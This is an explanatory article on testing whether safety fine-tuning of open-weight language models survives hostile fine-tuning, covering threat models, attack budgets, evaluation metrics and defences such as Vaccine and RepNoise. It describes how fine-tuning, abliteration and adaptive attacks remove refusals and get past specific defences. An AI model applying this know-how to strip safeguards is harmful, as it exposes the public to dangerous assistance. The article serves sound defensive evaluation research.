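# Testing whether safety fine-tuning survives further fine-tuning: threat models, attacker budgets and hyperparameter choices

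## What further training can do to a released model's safeguards

A large language model is a program that predicts text using several billion numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers set by training, usually in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from an enormous collection, and it picks up grammar, general knowledge and some information that could help a person do harm. The developer then trains it on a smaller, selected set of material so that it follows instructions. Part of this later training, called safety fine-tuning, teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, so anyone who has the weights can do it, and can use it to remove the safeguards that safety fine-tuning added.

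Researchers have therefore begun to test whether safeguards survive further training, and some have devised defences, which are training methods meant to make the safeguards last. These tests are hard to run well because the result depends on which attacker the tester has in mind. A safeguard can hold against one attacker and fail against another who only chooses different settings for the training run.

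### Open weights

Many of the best-known chatbots run on their developers' servers. Users never have access to the weights, and the developer can filter requests and answers, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download and run on their own computer, even offline. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that moderation, monitoring and access controls then no longer apply. A filter is separate software, so the person running the model can leave it out. The only safeguards that come with the download are those the developer trained into the weights, and the new holder can change those too. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call this freedom to modify the defining challenge of open-weight safety. A developer who later discovers a problem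 also cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

Many people make use of this freedom. According to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times, the creator of one free tool said it had produced more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Financial Times journalists stripped the safeguards from one of Meta's models in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Google responded that the technique is a known challenge for all open models.

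A more systematic count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers the model-sharing site Hugging Face from January 2024 to March 2026. It found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies that users had repackaged for easier use. The copies sit in separate accounts and on separate sites, so taking down an original does not make the model unavailable. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports over 6,000 models on Hugging Face altered by a single method, abliteration, compared with about 600 in 2024. The 6,000 figure probably includes repackaged copies. Abliteration suppresses refusal by editing the weights directly, without fine-tuning. These counts are good evidence that altered models spread widely and stay available, but they don't measure how well fine-tuning attacks work.

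### Refusing and not knowing

Most safeguards in released models are trained refusals. The developer trains the model to imitate example refusals of harmful requests, or has people compare the model's answers and trains it towards the ones they prefer. Either way, the model retains what it learned in pretraining, so an attacker who wants that information only has to stop the model from refusing.

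The other kind of safeguard is a lack of knowledge, which leaves the model unable to give a useful answer. O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents on dual-use biology out of the pretraining data and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what was left. An attacker then has to supply the missing material and teach it to the model, which is more work. In their experiments, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as much hostile training as models whose safeguards came from post-training methods. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance because a search tool had fetched it.

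A developer can instead try to remove knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this by training the model so that hazardous text no longer produced its usual pattern of internal activity, while harmless text still did. It is doubtful how fully such methods remove knowledge, because Qi and colleagues found that they often leave the information in the model in a form that is easy to recover. A model that has lost a piece of knowledge and one that merely suppresses it can give identical answers, and further training is one of the few ways to tell them apart.

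### One fine-tuning run, step by step

One example is the test attack in *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026). Its training data consisted of 9,000 harmful requests from a public research collection, each paired with an answer that complies.

Given the request in each example, the model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) of the target answer. The loss measures how badly the model did. This run used the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of the answer, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. The value of −log p is about 0.7 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for one with a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the loss by raising the probabilities of the tokens in the harmful answers, so the model comes to produce those answers.

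The gradient tells the training program how to get there. It lists, for each trainable parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. In the simplest method each parameter then moves a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

new θ = old θ − η × gradient

Here θ stands for the parameters and η for the learning rate, which controls the size of the move. A very low rate hardly changes the model during the run, while a very high one can wreck its general ability along with its refusals. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Most language-model training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which keep running averages of each parameter's past gradients and use them to scale its updates. The same learning rate can therefore produce quite different updates under different optimisers.

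For each update, the program computes the gradient on a small group of examples, called a batch, because using all 9,000 every time would be slow. Each batch in this run held eight examples. One update is called a step, and one pass through all 9,000 examples, which takes 1,125 steps, is called an epoch. The run lasted three epochs, or 3,375 steps.

The learning rate varied over those steps. It rose from zero to its peak during the first 337, a phase called warm-up that keeps the earliest updates from being too large. It then decayed along a cosine curve, slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. This pattern, called the schedule, stretches over the planned length of the run, so the first hundred steps of this attack used lower learning rates overall than a complete hundred-step attack with the same peak would have. For this reason, Zloczower and colleagues note that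 their early measurements do not show the least training an attacker would need.

Finally, the result depends partly on chance. The program shuffles the examples and may give some new parameters random starting values. Both come from a random-number generator whose starting point is the seed, so changing the seed produces a somewhat different model even if the runs are otherwise identical. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that they used one seed per run.

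Hyperparameters are the settings someone chooses before training, as opposed to the weights that training adjusts. In one of their case studies, Qi and colleagues list each attack's dataset, learning rate, schedule, optimiser, number of steps and batch size, and whether it trained all of the weights.

### Full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA

Full-parameter fine-tuning updates every weight. It is the most flexible method and needs the most memory, because the computer has to store a gradient and the optimiser's running averages for each of several billion weights.

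Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the common cheap alternative. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the guess that adapting a model to a new task requires only a simple kind of change to its weights. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, exactly as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with

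W₀ + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. Since B starts out as all zeros, the added term is zero too, and the model behaves at first just as it did before.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 32, LoRA trains 262,144 numbers instead, one sixty-fourth as many. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the training memory for OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ to get an ordinary model of the original size.

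LoRA is the most common setting for fine-tuning open-weight models, according to *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026). But the paper also tests its proposed defence against full-parameter attacks, because anyone who downloads a model can use either method. An evaluation that uses only LoRA does not test the more flexible attack.

### Measuring harm, knowledge and ability

To find out what a fine-tuning run has done, an evaluator needs to measure at least how harmful the model has become and how capable it still is.

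The obvious way to measure harmfulness is to send the model forbidden requests and count how often it fails to refuse. That turns out to be misleading. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published trick that was supposed to defeat GPT-4's refusals 43% of the time by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent text. Their own measure, StrongREJECT, asks a second language model to judge each answer on three points: whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is. The last two are marks from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the score is

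(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, as does a willing answer without content. A willing answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. Compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers on the same 0-to-1 scale, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by an average of 0.48, while StrongREJECT overstated it by an average of 0.01.

StrongREJECT also includes 313 requests, but evaluators do not always use them. Zloczower and colleagues applied its judge to 1,000 requests from the same collection as their training data, keeping the test and training sets separate. StrongREJECT scores from different papers may therefore be based on different requests. Some papers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests whose answers a judge marks as unsafe.

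The usual test for safeguards that rely on a model lacking dangerous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, from Li and colleagues. Its questions are multiple-choice with four options each, and the score is the percentage answered correctly, so guessing gives about 25%. The first version had 4,157 questions. The current version has 3,668, which *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. To avoid publishing anything dangerous, the question writers asked about knowledge that is closely related to the hazardous material or leads up to it. Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a high score does not prove a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. Low scores also need careful interpretation, because Qi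 and colleagues found cases in which WMDP accuracy did not track whether a model had really unlearned the material.

General capability is most often measured with MMLU, a set of roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor. Both are scored by the percentage correct. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for comparing attacks, uses a sample of 560 MMLU-Pro questions to check that an attacked model is still useful. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by a tenth or more, its scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding each did the same in 79% to 89% of cases, which is decent support for relying on one test.

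### Harmless training can weaken refusals too

Refusals can also disappear when nobody is trying to remove them. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on 100 everyday instructions with no harmful content. Their settings work out to 25 training steps. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. MMLU accuracy also fell, from 69% to 55%, so the run did some general damage, but the loss of refusals was much larger.

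The lost behaviour was easy to restore. Ten examples of refusals were enough to return the success rate to zero after such a run. In a version of the model that had received extra refusal training beforehand, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing the weights. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning had disturbed the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, but had left the recognition largely intact.

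They repeated the experiment with LoRA. After 100 harmless examples, the attack success rate was 2.4%, slightly lower than before training, and MMLU had barely changed. After 5,000 examples, the attack success rate was 44.8%. The comparison between methods does not isolate LoRA's effect, because the LoRA runs also used a learning rate four times as high and a larger batch, and each method had only one group of settings. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a gentler way of fine-tuning, reports that ordinary LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in two models, though less than harmful data did. Hossain and colleagues, who searched over many settings for each model, found that harmless fine-tuning raised harmfulness under either method, with little loss of capability. The 2.4% figure comes from one small set of runs, and a developer who treated it as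 a property of the model would have been misled.

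## Writing down the threat model

A tester who wants to turn an attack success rate such as 2.4% into a claim about safety has to say whom the safeguard should withstand and what those people can do. Security researchers call this description a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences in machine learning, divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They treat it as part of the defence, because without it no experiment can properly contradict the developer's claim. For example, the claim "this model resists fine-tuning" can't be refuted if the developer may decide afterwards which runs count. It is false if it covers every possible run, since Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough training on enough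 data undoes any safeguard.

### A bounded claim: the TL-15 safe

Qi and colleagues suggest a better way to state such claims, modelled on the ratings given to safes. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, rates a safe TL-15 if it withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating doesn't cover longer attacks or the use of explosives.

The test conditions matter as much as the number in the rating. According to *UL Rated Safes*, an account of the procedure by the manufacturer American Security, two testers get the engineering drawings beforehand and about 20 minutes to plan, and the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe. They may use hammers of up to eight pounds and drills of up to half an inch, but not power saws, which are part of the harder TL-30 test. The safe fails if they defeat the lock or cut an opening of six square inches.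 The test also limits where they attack. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) lists TL-15 as a test of the door and front face, with a separate class, TL-15X6, for the door and body together. American Security also mentions a TL-15 body test, but it lasts only five minutes.

The rating limits the attackers' tools and time but puts almost no limit on their knowledge. In many tests of fine-tuning defences, by contrast, the tester runs a standard recipe, as if the attacker had never heard of the defence, and doesn't state the limits on time and tools.

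### What the tester has to state

The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. One attacker wants a model that stops refusing, another wants to recover knowledge that the developer removed, and a third wants to teach the model a harmful skill it never had. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), which sets out formal conditions for a successful defence, lets the defender define harm but requires a threshold, the highest harmfulness score the defender will accept. The natural choice is the safeguarded model's score before any attack. A weaker choice is to accept any score below that of an undefended model after the same attack, but the paper does not regard this as a real defence. A developer who doesn't specify the attacker's goal can report whichever measure gave a good result. Qi and colleagues found that a model with a defence meant to block access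 to weapons knowledge complied with other kinds of harmful requests more often than the original model did.

Access means whether the attacker has the model's weights or can only use a service that fine-tunes the model for customers. If a paper doesn't specify which, readers may assume that a downloadable model has protections that only work while a provider is running it.

Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a defender should assume the adversary knows how the system works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by using the system. An open-weight model has no good place for such a secret, because the attacker holds every parameter and the developer cannot issue new ones to people who already have a copy. If the tester doesn't state what the attacker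 knew, readers cannot tell whether a failed attack was informed by knowledge of the defence.

The threat model should also state how much data the attacker has, what kind it is, and how it relates to the data used to build the defence. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes that the defender never sees the attacker's examples, and so requires separate sets for attack and defence. A modest version of this test leaves one category of harm, such as animal abuse, out of the defence and attacks with that category. A harder version builds the defence on toxic text and attacks with harmful questions and answers. If the two sets overlap, a good result may show only that the defence works against the examples it was trained on.

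Research on fine-tuning attacks departs from older practice by limiting the attacker's compute. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences for image classifiers and called it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially. They argued that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes a second. Defences against harmful fine-tuning can't meet that standard. Casper and colleagues hold that they can only hope to make harmful training sufficiently onerous, so a test has to measure the resources an attacker needs. The objection still applies to limits that a tester picks for convenience. A limit needs a reason from outside the experiment, such as what a plausible attacker could pay. But some limit has to be stated, because without one a defence that lasted 100 steps looks the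 same as one that lasted 10,000. For the upper limit, *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* assumes an attacker who cannot afford to train a large model from scratch. An attacker who could afford to would not need the released model.

The number of attempts is separate from the length of each run. Suppose an attack succeeds with one seed in five and runs are independent. Five runs then give the attacker a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵), and ten runs give 89%. An attacker who works offline can repeat a run without anyone noticing and keep only the best model. A paper that reports a single run therefore tests only an attacker who tries once. Qi and colleagues overturned two published results partly by rerunning the same attacks with different seeds.

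Testers seldom write down the attacker's expertise, and when they leave it out, they can mistake their own errors for strengths of the defence. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how they were applied. Most people who want to misuse a model have modest skills, but they can download one whose safeguards a more capable person has removed. Public sites host thousands of these altered models. For open weights, the relevant expertise is therefore that of the most skilled person willing to share the result.

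Tools are the kinds of modification the claim covers. The developers of RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's internal activity on harmful questions towards random noise, considered only fine-tuning and left out other tools such as pruning, which deletes selected weights. This restriction is legitimate if it is explicit, but it is narrow. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks without fine-tuning, such as abliteration, get past defences of this type. Carlini and colleagues would not call such a result a break, since the developers never claimed to stop those attacks, but they consider it worth publishing because it may show that the defence has little practical use. If the developers never listed the tools, readers cannot tell whether an attack has broken the defence or falls outside its claim.

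The last component is the capability constraint. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability, which in their experiments means losing no more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score. When they dropped this condition, the search for the highest harmfulness score turned up badly damaged models, whose answers the judge rated as harmful but which might be of little practical use. They present the constraint as a practical precaution and acknowledge that some attackers may not need the model to keep its general ability. An attacker who wants one narrow kind of help might accept a model that has become poor at everything else, so a strict constraint can exclude a few real attacks along with many spurious ones.

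### Worst-case harm within a budget

These components make it possible to write the claim as a formula. Let θ stand for the weights the developer releases. An attack, a, is a complete description of what somebody does to them, including the data, the hyperparameters and the seed. It may consist of several runs from which the attacker keeps the best. The result is a new model, a(θ), with a harmfulness score h and a capability score c. Let A(B) be the set of all attacks that use only the permitted tools and stay within the budget B. The worst-case harm is then

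H(B) = max h(a(θ)), over every a in A(B) for which c(a(θ)) ≥ c_min

where c_min is the capability floor. In words, H(B) is the highest harmfulness that anyone within the budget can reach without wrecking the model.

A fixed protocol runs one attack, a₀, with settings chosen in advance. If a₀ is within the budget and leaves the model above the floor, it is one of the attacks over which the formula takes the maximum. A maximum is never smaller than any of the values it ranges over, so

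h(a₀(θ)) ≤ H(B)

The fixed attack gives a lower bound on worst-case harm. If robustness means one minus harmfulness, the inequality turns round:

1 − H(B) ≤ 1 − h(a₀(θ))

The robustness in the fixed test is thus an upper bound on the robustness the developer wants to know about.

Suppose a defended model scores 0.05 for harmfulness at release and 0.15 after the fixed attack, so its developer reports a robustness of 0.85. A second tester changes the learning rate, uses the same budget and gets a score of 0.60 with 95% of the original capability. A third run reaches 0.80 but halves the capability. If a run must keep at least 90% of the original capability to count, the third run is excluded, so worst-case harm is at least 0.60 and robustness is at most 0.40. The developer couldn't have known from the first measurement how much 0.85 overstated robustness. Further attacks might raise the lower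 bound on harm, but they can't reduce it.

The fixed attack's score is a lower bound only if the attack keeps the model at or above the floor. Otherwise, the tester has learned only that harm is at least what it was at release, since an attacker can always leave the model alone. The bound holds for true scores, but testers estimate these from a limited set of requests with an imperfect judge, so a measured lower bound carries some error.

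H(B) cannot fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits everything a smaller one did. The harmfulness of a particular run may well decline if training goes on too long, but the attacker can go back to an earlier copy of the model. Testers can easily use this to check their attacks. Carlini and colleagues tell them to verify that a larger budget makes their attacks more successful, and if it doesn't, the likely fault is in the attack.

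*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines strong and weak resistance in terms that fit this notation. A model has strong resistance if its harmfulness stays at or below the defender's threshold however long the attacker trains, and weak resistance if it stays there for a stated number of steps. The paper's formulas follow a single training procedure, though it recommends trying many learning rates. Replacing that procedure's score with H(B) extends the definitions to everything the attacker could do with the same budget.

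To prove that H(B) stays below some value, testers would need an argument that covers every permitted attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* urges researchers to look for mathematical guarantees, such as a minimum number of examples needed to undo a defence. Carlini and colleagues note that in the older work on images, such proofs covered only specific sets of examples, and usually only networks designed to make the proof possible. Without a proof, testers have lower bounds on harm and their own judgement about how hard they searched for attacks.

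### The defender moves first

Zloczower and colleagues draw attention to the order of events. The defender settles on a defence and releases the weights. The attacker then looks at those weights and decides what to do, including how long to train. A defender can prepare for longer attacks by training longer, but has to stop at some point, and the attacker chooses a budget after that. Leaving the capability floor aside, the defender's problem is

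min over θ of max over a of h(a(θ))

where the attacker's choice of a comes second and can depend on θ.

A fixed protocol reverses this order. The developer knows the attack before finishing the defence and looks for weights that do well against it. This problem is easier, and the developer can solve it without making the model safer against other attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing with the same attack that the developer used in training, because the defence may fit that attack too closely and the test will then probably overestimate robustness.

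The provider of a fine-tuning service has more ways to defend a model than a developer who releases the weights. Customers send in data, and the provider trains the model and keeps the weights, so it can inspect the data, change the training procedure, test the result or refuse to run it. Hossain and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before release, during later fine-tuning or after it, and only the first kind still works once people can download the model. Some methods act at more than one of these points. Antibody, a defence cited by Zloczower and colleagues, first prepares the model and then gives the customer's training examples different weights during fine-tuning, so only its first stage applies to an open-weight model.

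A provider can also undo a release. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, with partial access first, so that developers can watch how people use a model and revise its safeguards before releasing the weights. This delays the defender's last move, but the attacker still moves after it.

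Qi and colleagues observe that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too, and that monitoring fine-tuning services may be difficult. But an attacker using a service must also get harmful data past the provider's checks, for instance by mixing a little of it into harmless data. Someone with the weights faces no such checks, so Hossain and colleagues used only harmful examples when they adapted these covert attacks to open models. A defence that held against diluted data on a service may not have been tested against purely harmful data, which is the attack that matters when the weights can be downloaded.

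### Oblivious and adaptive attackers

An oblivious attacker runs a standard recipe without regard to the defence, while an adaptive attacker studies the defence first and chooses the attack accordingly. Several years before fine-tuning defences appeared, researchers studying adversarial examples argued over which kind of attacker to test against. Adversarial examples are inputs, typically photographs with changes too slight to notice, that cause a classifier to give the wrong answer.

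Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR, all of which their developers had claimed were robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven of the defences worked by depriving the attacker of a useful gradient, sometimes unintentionally. The standard attack follows the gradient towards an image that the classifier gets wrong, so it stalled even though such images still existed. Athalye and colleagues got round this by replacing the part that blocked the gradient with a smooth approximation, or by averaging over the randomness a defence had introduced. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's developers had set.

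One of these cases, a defence that recoded the colours of an image into coarse steps, is especially relevant to fixed protocols. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure with the original attack, then brought accuracy down to 30% with their own. Adversarial training without the recoding kept about 50% accuracy when images were changed by the same amount. The original test overstated the combined defence's robustness enough to hide that adding the recoding had made the classifier less robust.

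The other two of the nine defences both relied on adversarial training, and even with thorough testing, Athalye and colleagues could not push their robustness below what their developers had claimed.

Carlini and colleagues concluded from this history that there is "no justification" for studying a zero-knowledge attacker, their term for an oblivious one, and that resisting such an attacker is a bare minimum. Their judgement is about defences that pass the test; a failure is still informative, because a defence that an oblivious attacker can break will not stop a better-informed one. An earlier paper had used oblivious attackers to show that some defences failed even against them, and its authors later asked others not to cite it as support for testing only against oblivious attackers.

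The advice spread quickly but was not enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, report that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and to nearly all by the time they wrote. They tested thirteen recent defences and got past every one. They had picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, and they allow that some of the underlying techniques may still have merit. The developers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks used only well-known techniques and were simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues' main conclusion is that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis.

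When a paper calls an attack "adaptive", a reader should therefore check what the tester learned about the defence and how that shaped the attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for example, uses the word for attacks with different training settings, different losses and a different order of harmful and harmless data. Variations like these make a test broader, but by the definition that Athalye and colleagues use, an attack is adaptive only if somebody constructs it after the defence is complete and it exploits knowledge of how that defence works.

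Fine-tuning attacks differ from the image precedent in two ways. Attackers in the image studies could make only small changes to an input, whereas someone with the weights can change them as much as they like. This suggests that fine-tuning defences face a harder task than the image defences did. Each fine-tuning attempt also requires a training run, so a wide search takes more compute for both testers and attackers. This suggests that testers will find it harder to discover failures than they did in the image studies.

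### What a fixed protocol can support

There is still a good case for fixed protocols, based largely on the distinction Qi and colleagues make between average-case safety and worst-case security. Average-case safety concerns ordinary users who adapt a model for a harmless purpose and may accidentally weaken its refusals. It should be measured by the mean of h over the fine-tuning runs that people typically carry out. Worst-case security concerns adversaries who set out to remove the refusals, and should be measured by the maximum of h, H(B).

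Carlini and colleagues say that a few hundred or a few thousand random cases are often enough to estimate a mean, but random sampling is a poor way to find a maximum. In their example, a system fails once in a billion times. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an adversary would search for it deliberately. A fixed set of fine-tuning runs with common datasets and usual settings can therefore support a claim about accidental damage, provided that the runs resemble what users really do. Qi and colleagues regard protection against accidental damage alone as progress, as long as the developer says that it is limited.

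A shared protocol also puts results on one scale and lets other groups repeat them. Hossain and colleagues describe a field in which each group picks its own attacks, threat models and measures. A fixed protocol takes less compute too. Trying forty settings means training and scoring forty models, while a fixed protocol needs only one, so a developer can run the test on every new version of a defence. Holding an attack constant can also isolate a cause. Zloczower and colleagues kept the data and the training objective the same and increased only the duration, so that nobody could attribute the rise in harmfulness to a cleverer attack.

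The comparison holds only for the attack tested, though. Suppose two defended models score 0.2 and 0.4 under the same protocol. The first did better against that attack, but each score is only a lower bound on the worst case, which might be 0.7 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. Such a reversal happened with the image defence that recoded colours.

A fixed protocol is most conclusive when the defence fails. A single run that removes the safeguard, stays within the budget and leaves the model capable refutes every claim whose threat model includes that run. If the defence passes, the result supports only a claim about the attack the tester ran. For example, the tester can report that harmfulness was 0.15 after 1,000 steps of this procedure, but not that the safeguard survives 1,000 steps of fine-tuning in general.

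A claim about deliberate attackers needs to state the limits of the attack tested, as a safe's rating does. For image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues suggest a sentence giving the accuracy, the permitted size of change and the attacker's access. An equivalent for fine-tuning, with invented figures, could read: "Two specialists who knew the defence made 50 attempts, using LoRA or full-parameter fine-tuning, with up to 10,000 harmful examples and 5,000 steps per attempt. No resulting model scored above 0.2 on StrongREJECT while keeping 90% of its MMLU-Pro accuracy." This doesn't prove that no attack within those limits would succeed, but other researchers can repeat the search under the same limits, and a single successful run would show that the first team had missed something.

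## Finding out which attacker a defence was built to resist

A tester who knows exactly how a model's defence works can start planning an attack from the training objective, the quantity the developer minimised when building the defence. In most defences, this objective includes a simple stand-in for the attacker, because the developer can't know what people will do with the released weights. The model learns to withstand this stand-in, which might be a small disturbance of its internal activity or a short fine-tuning run. If the model then resists a similar attack, that is weak evidence that it would resist other attackers.

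Zloczower and colleagues examined fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and classified each by how it is meant to disrupt an attack and how its objective represents the attacker. An evaluator who knows both can work out what to measure and which attacks to try.

### Anchoring and self-destruction

A successful attack produces a model that is harmful and still capable, so a defence can work by preventing either. Anchoring defences, as Zloczower and colleagues call them, try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction defences let the model learn it but try to make it lose its general capability in the process. The table groups the fifteen methods by these two strategies and by the four kinds of stand-in, which the paper calls loss templates.

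| Stand-in for the attacker | Anchoring | Self-destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote | |
| Removal of harmful information | RepNoise, KT-IPA | |
| Simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, KT-IPA | CTRAP |
| Coupling of harmful to benign behaviour | | SEAM, SDD |

The boundaries between the templates are loose. KT-IPA combines two of them, and the paper's tables list AntiDote under bounded perturbations while its text puts it under simulated attacks. An evaluator should therefore read a defence's objective rather than rely on its label.

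A defence's strategy determines what the evaluator has to measure. For an anchoring defence, the main result is harmfulness after the attack, and capability is a check that the attack didn't wreck the model. For a self-destruction defence, the main result is the loss of capability. This loss counts in the defence's favour only if the undefended reference keeps its capability under the same attack, because otherwise the attack alone may have caused the damage.

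The templates share some notation. The harmful loss, L_h, is the model's average prediction loss on harmful requests paired with answers that comply, so an attacker tries to lower it. The capability loss, L_c, is the same quantity for ordinary tasks, and the safety loss, L_s, is the same quantity for refusals of harmful requests. Every template includes the ordinary objective of safety training,

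L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

where θ again stands for the weights. Minimising it gives a model that refuses harmful requests and is otherwise useful. The templates differ in what they add.

### Bounded perturbations: Vaccine

Defences of this type minimise

[max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ)] + λ L_c(θ)

Here δ is a disturbance, Δ is the set of disturbances the developer allows for, usually all those up to a certain size, and λ sets how much extra the undisturbed model's capability counts. The model must keep refusing and stay useful under the worst disturbance in Δ. Some methods disturb the weights, as the formula suggests, while others disturb the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes text.

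Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, chose activations. They had observed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts the activations a model produces for its own safety-training examples, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. Vaccine prepares the model for such a shift by running it twice at every training step. The first run yields g_l, the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations of layer l, which points in the direction where a small change would harm the refusals most. The program then calculates a disturbance for each layer,

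ε_l = ρ × g_l / ‖g‖

where ‖g‖ is the length of all the layers' gradients taken together. The whole disturbance therefore has length ρ, a number the developer picks. In the second run, the program adds ε_l to the activations of each layer, computes the loss again and updates the weights to reduce it. The formula gives the worst disturbance only if the loss changes along a straight line as the activations move, which is a fair approximation when ρ is small. Running the model twice roughly doubled the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds for a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters.

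Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker was a customer of a fine-tuning service who hides some harmful examples among harmless ones. By default they used 1,000 examples, of which 10% were harmful. After this attack, a model with ordinary safety training gave unsafe answers to 55.2% of test requests, compared with 48.2% for a model trained with Vaccine. Vaccine's advantage was 9.8 percentage points when 5% of the data was harmful but only 3.4 points at 20%. Huang and colleagues play down the higher shares, arguing that a provider's screening would catch them more easily. That is reasonable for a service but not for downloaded weights, because no provider screens the data used to fine-tune them.

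Vaccine's objective limits the size of the shift, so it should be tested with attacks that push the activations further, through more steps, a higher learning rate and a larger share of harmful data. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried all of these in *Representation Noising*, which compares Vaccine with their own defence, RepNoise. They trained on harmful examples only and scored the answers from 0 to 1 with a harmfulness classifier. With 1,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.00003, Vaccine lowered the score from the undefended model's 0.47 to 0.28. With 10,000 examples it lowered the score only from 0.74 to 0.73, and with 1,000 examples and double the learning rate, from 0.73 to 0.70. A tenfold increase in ρ made almost no difference to any of these results, although the same increase had lowered the share of unsafe answers from 54.4% to 44.2% in the milder tests by Huang and colleagues.

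An evaluator can also check directly whether the attack has gone beyond the range covered in the defence's training. Huang and colleagues measured how far the activations for the safety-training examples moved during fine-tuning. If harmfulness starts to rise at about the point where this distance exceeds the range, the bound is a plausible cause of the failure. If harmfulness rises earlier, the defence is failing even within the range it was trained to resist.

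Other defences of this type suggest further tests. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) introduced T-Vaccine, which disturbs only selected layers during training to save memory, so the evaluator should include attacks that mainly change the layers it seldom selected. AntiDote trains against artificial LoRA modifications, so the obvious further test is full-parameter fine-tuning. LoX strengthens the main directions in which safety training moved the weights, in the hope of reaching a region where small changes matter less. Because it does not train against a disturbance, there is no stated ρ to exceed, and the evaluator has to find the limit by increasing the strength of the attack.

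### Removing harmful information: RepNoise

A different approach is to destroy whatever in the model an attacker would build on. The objective is

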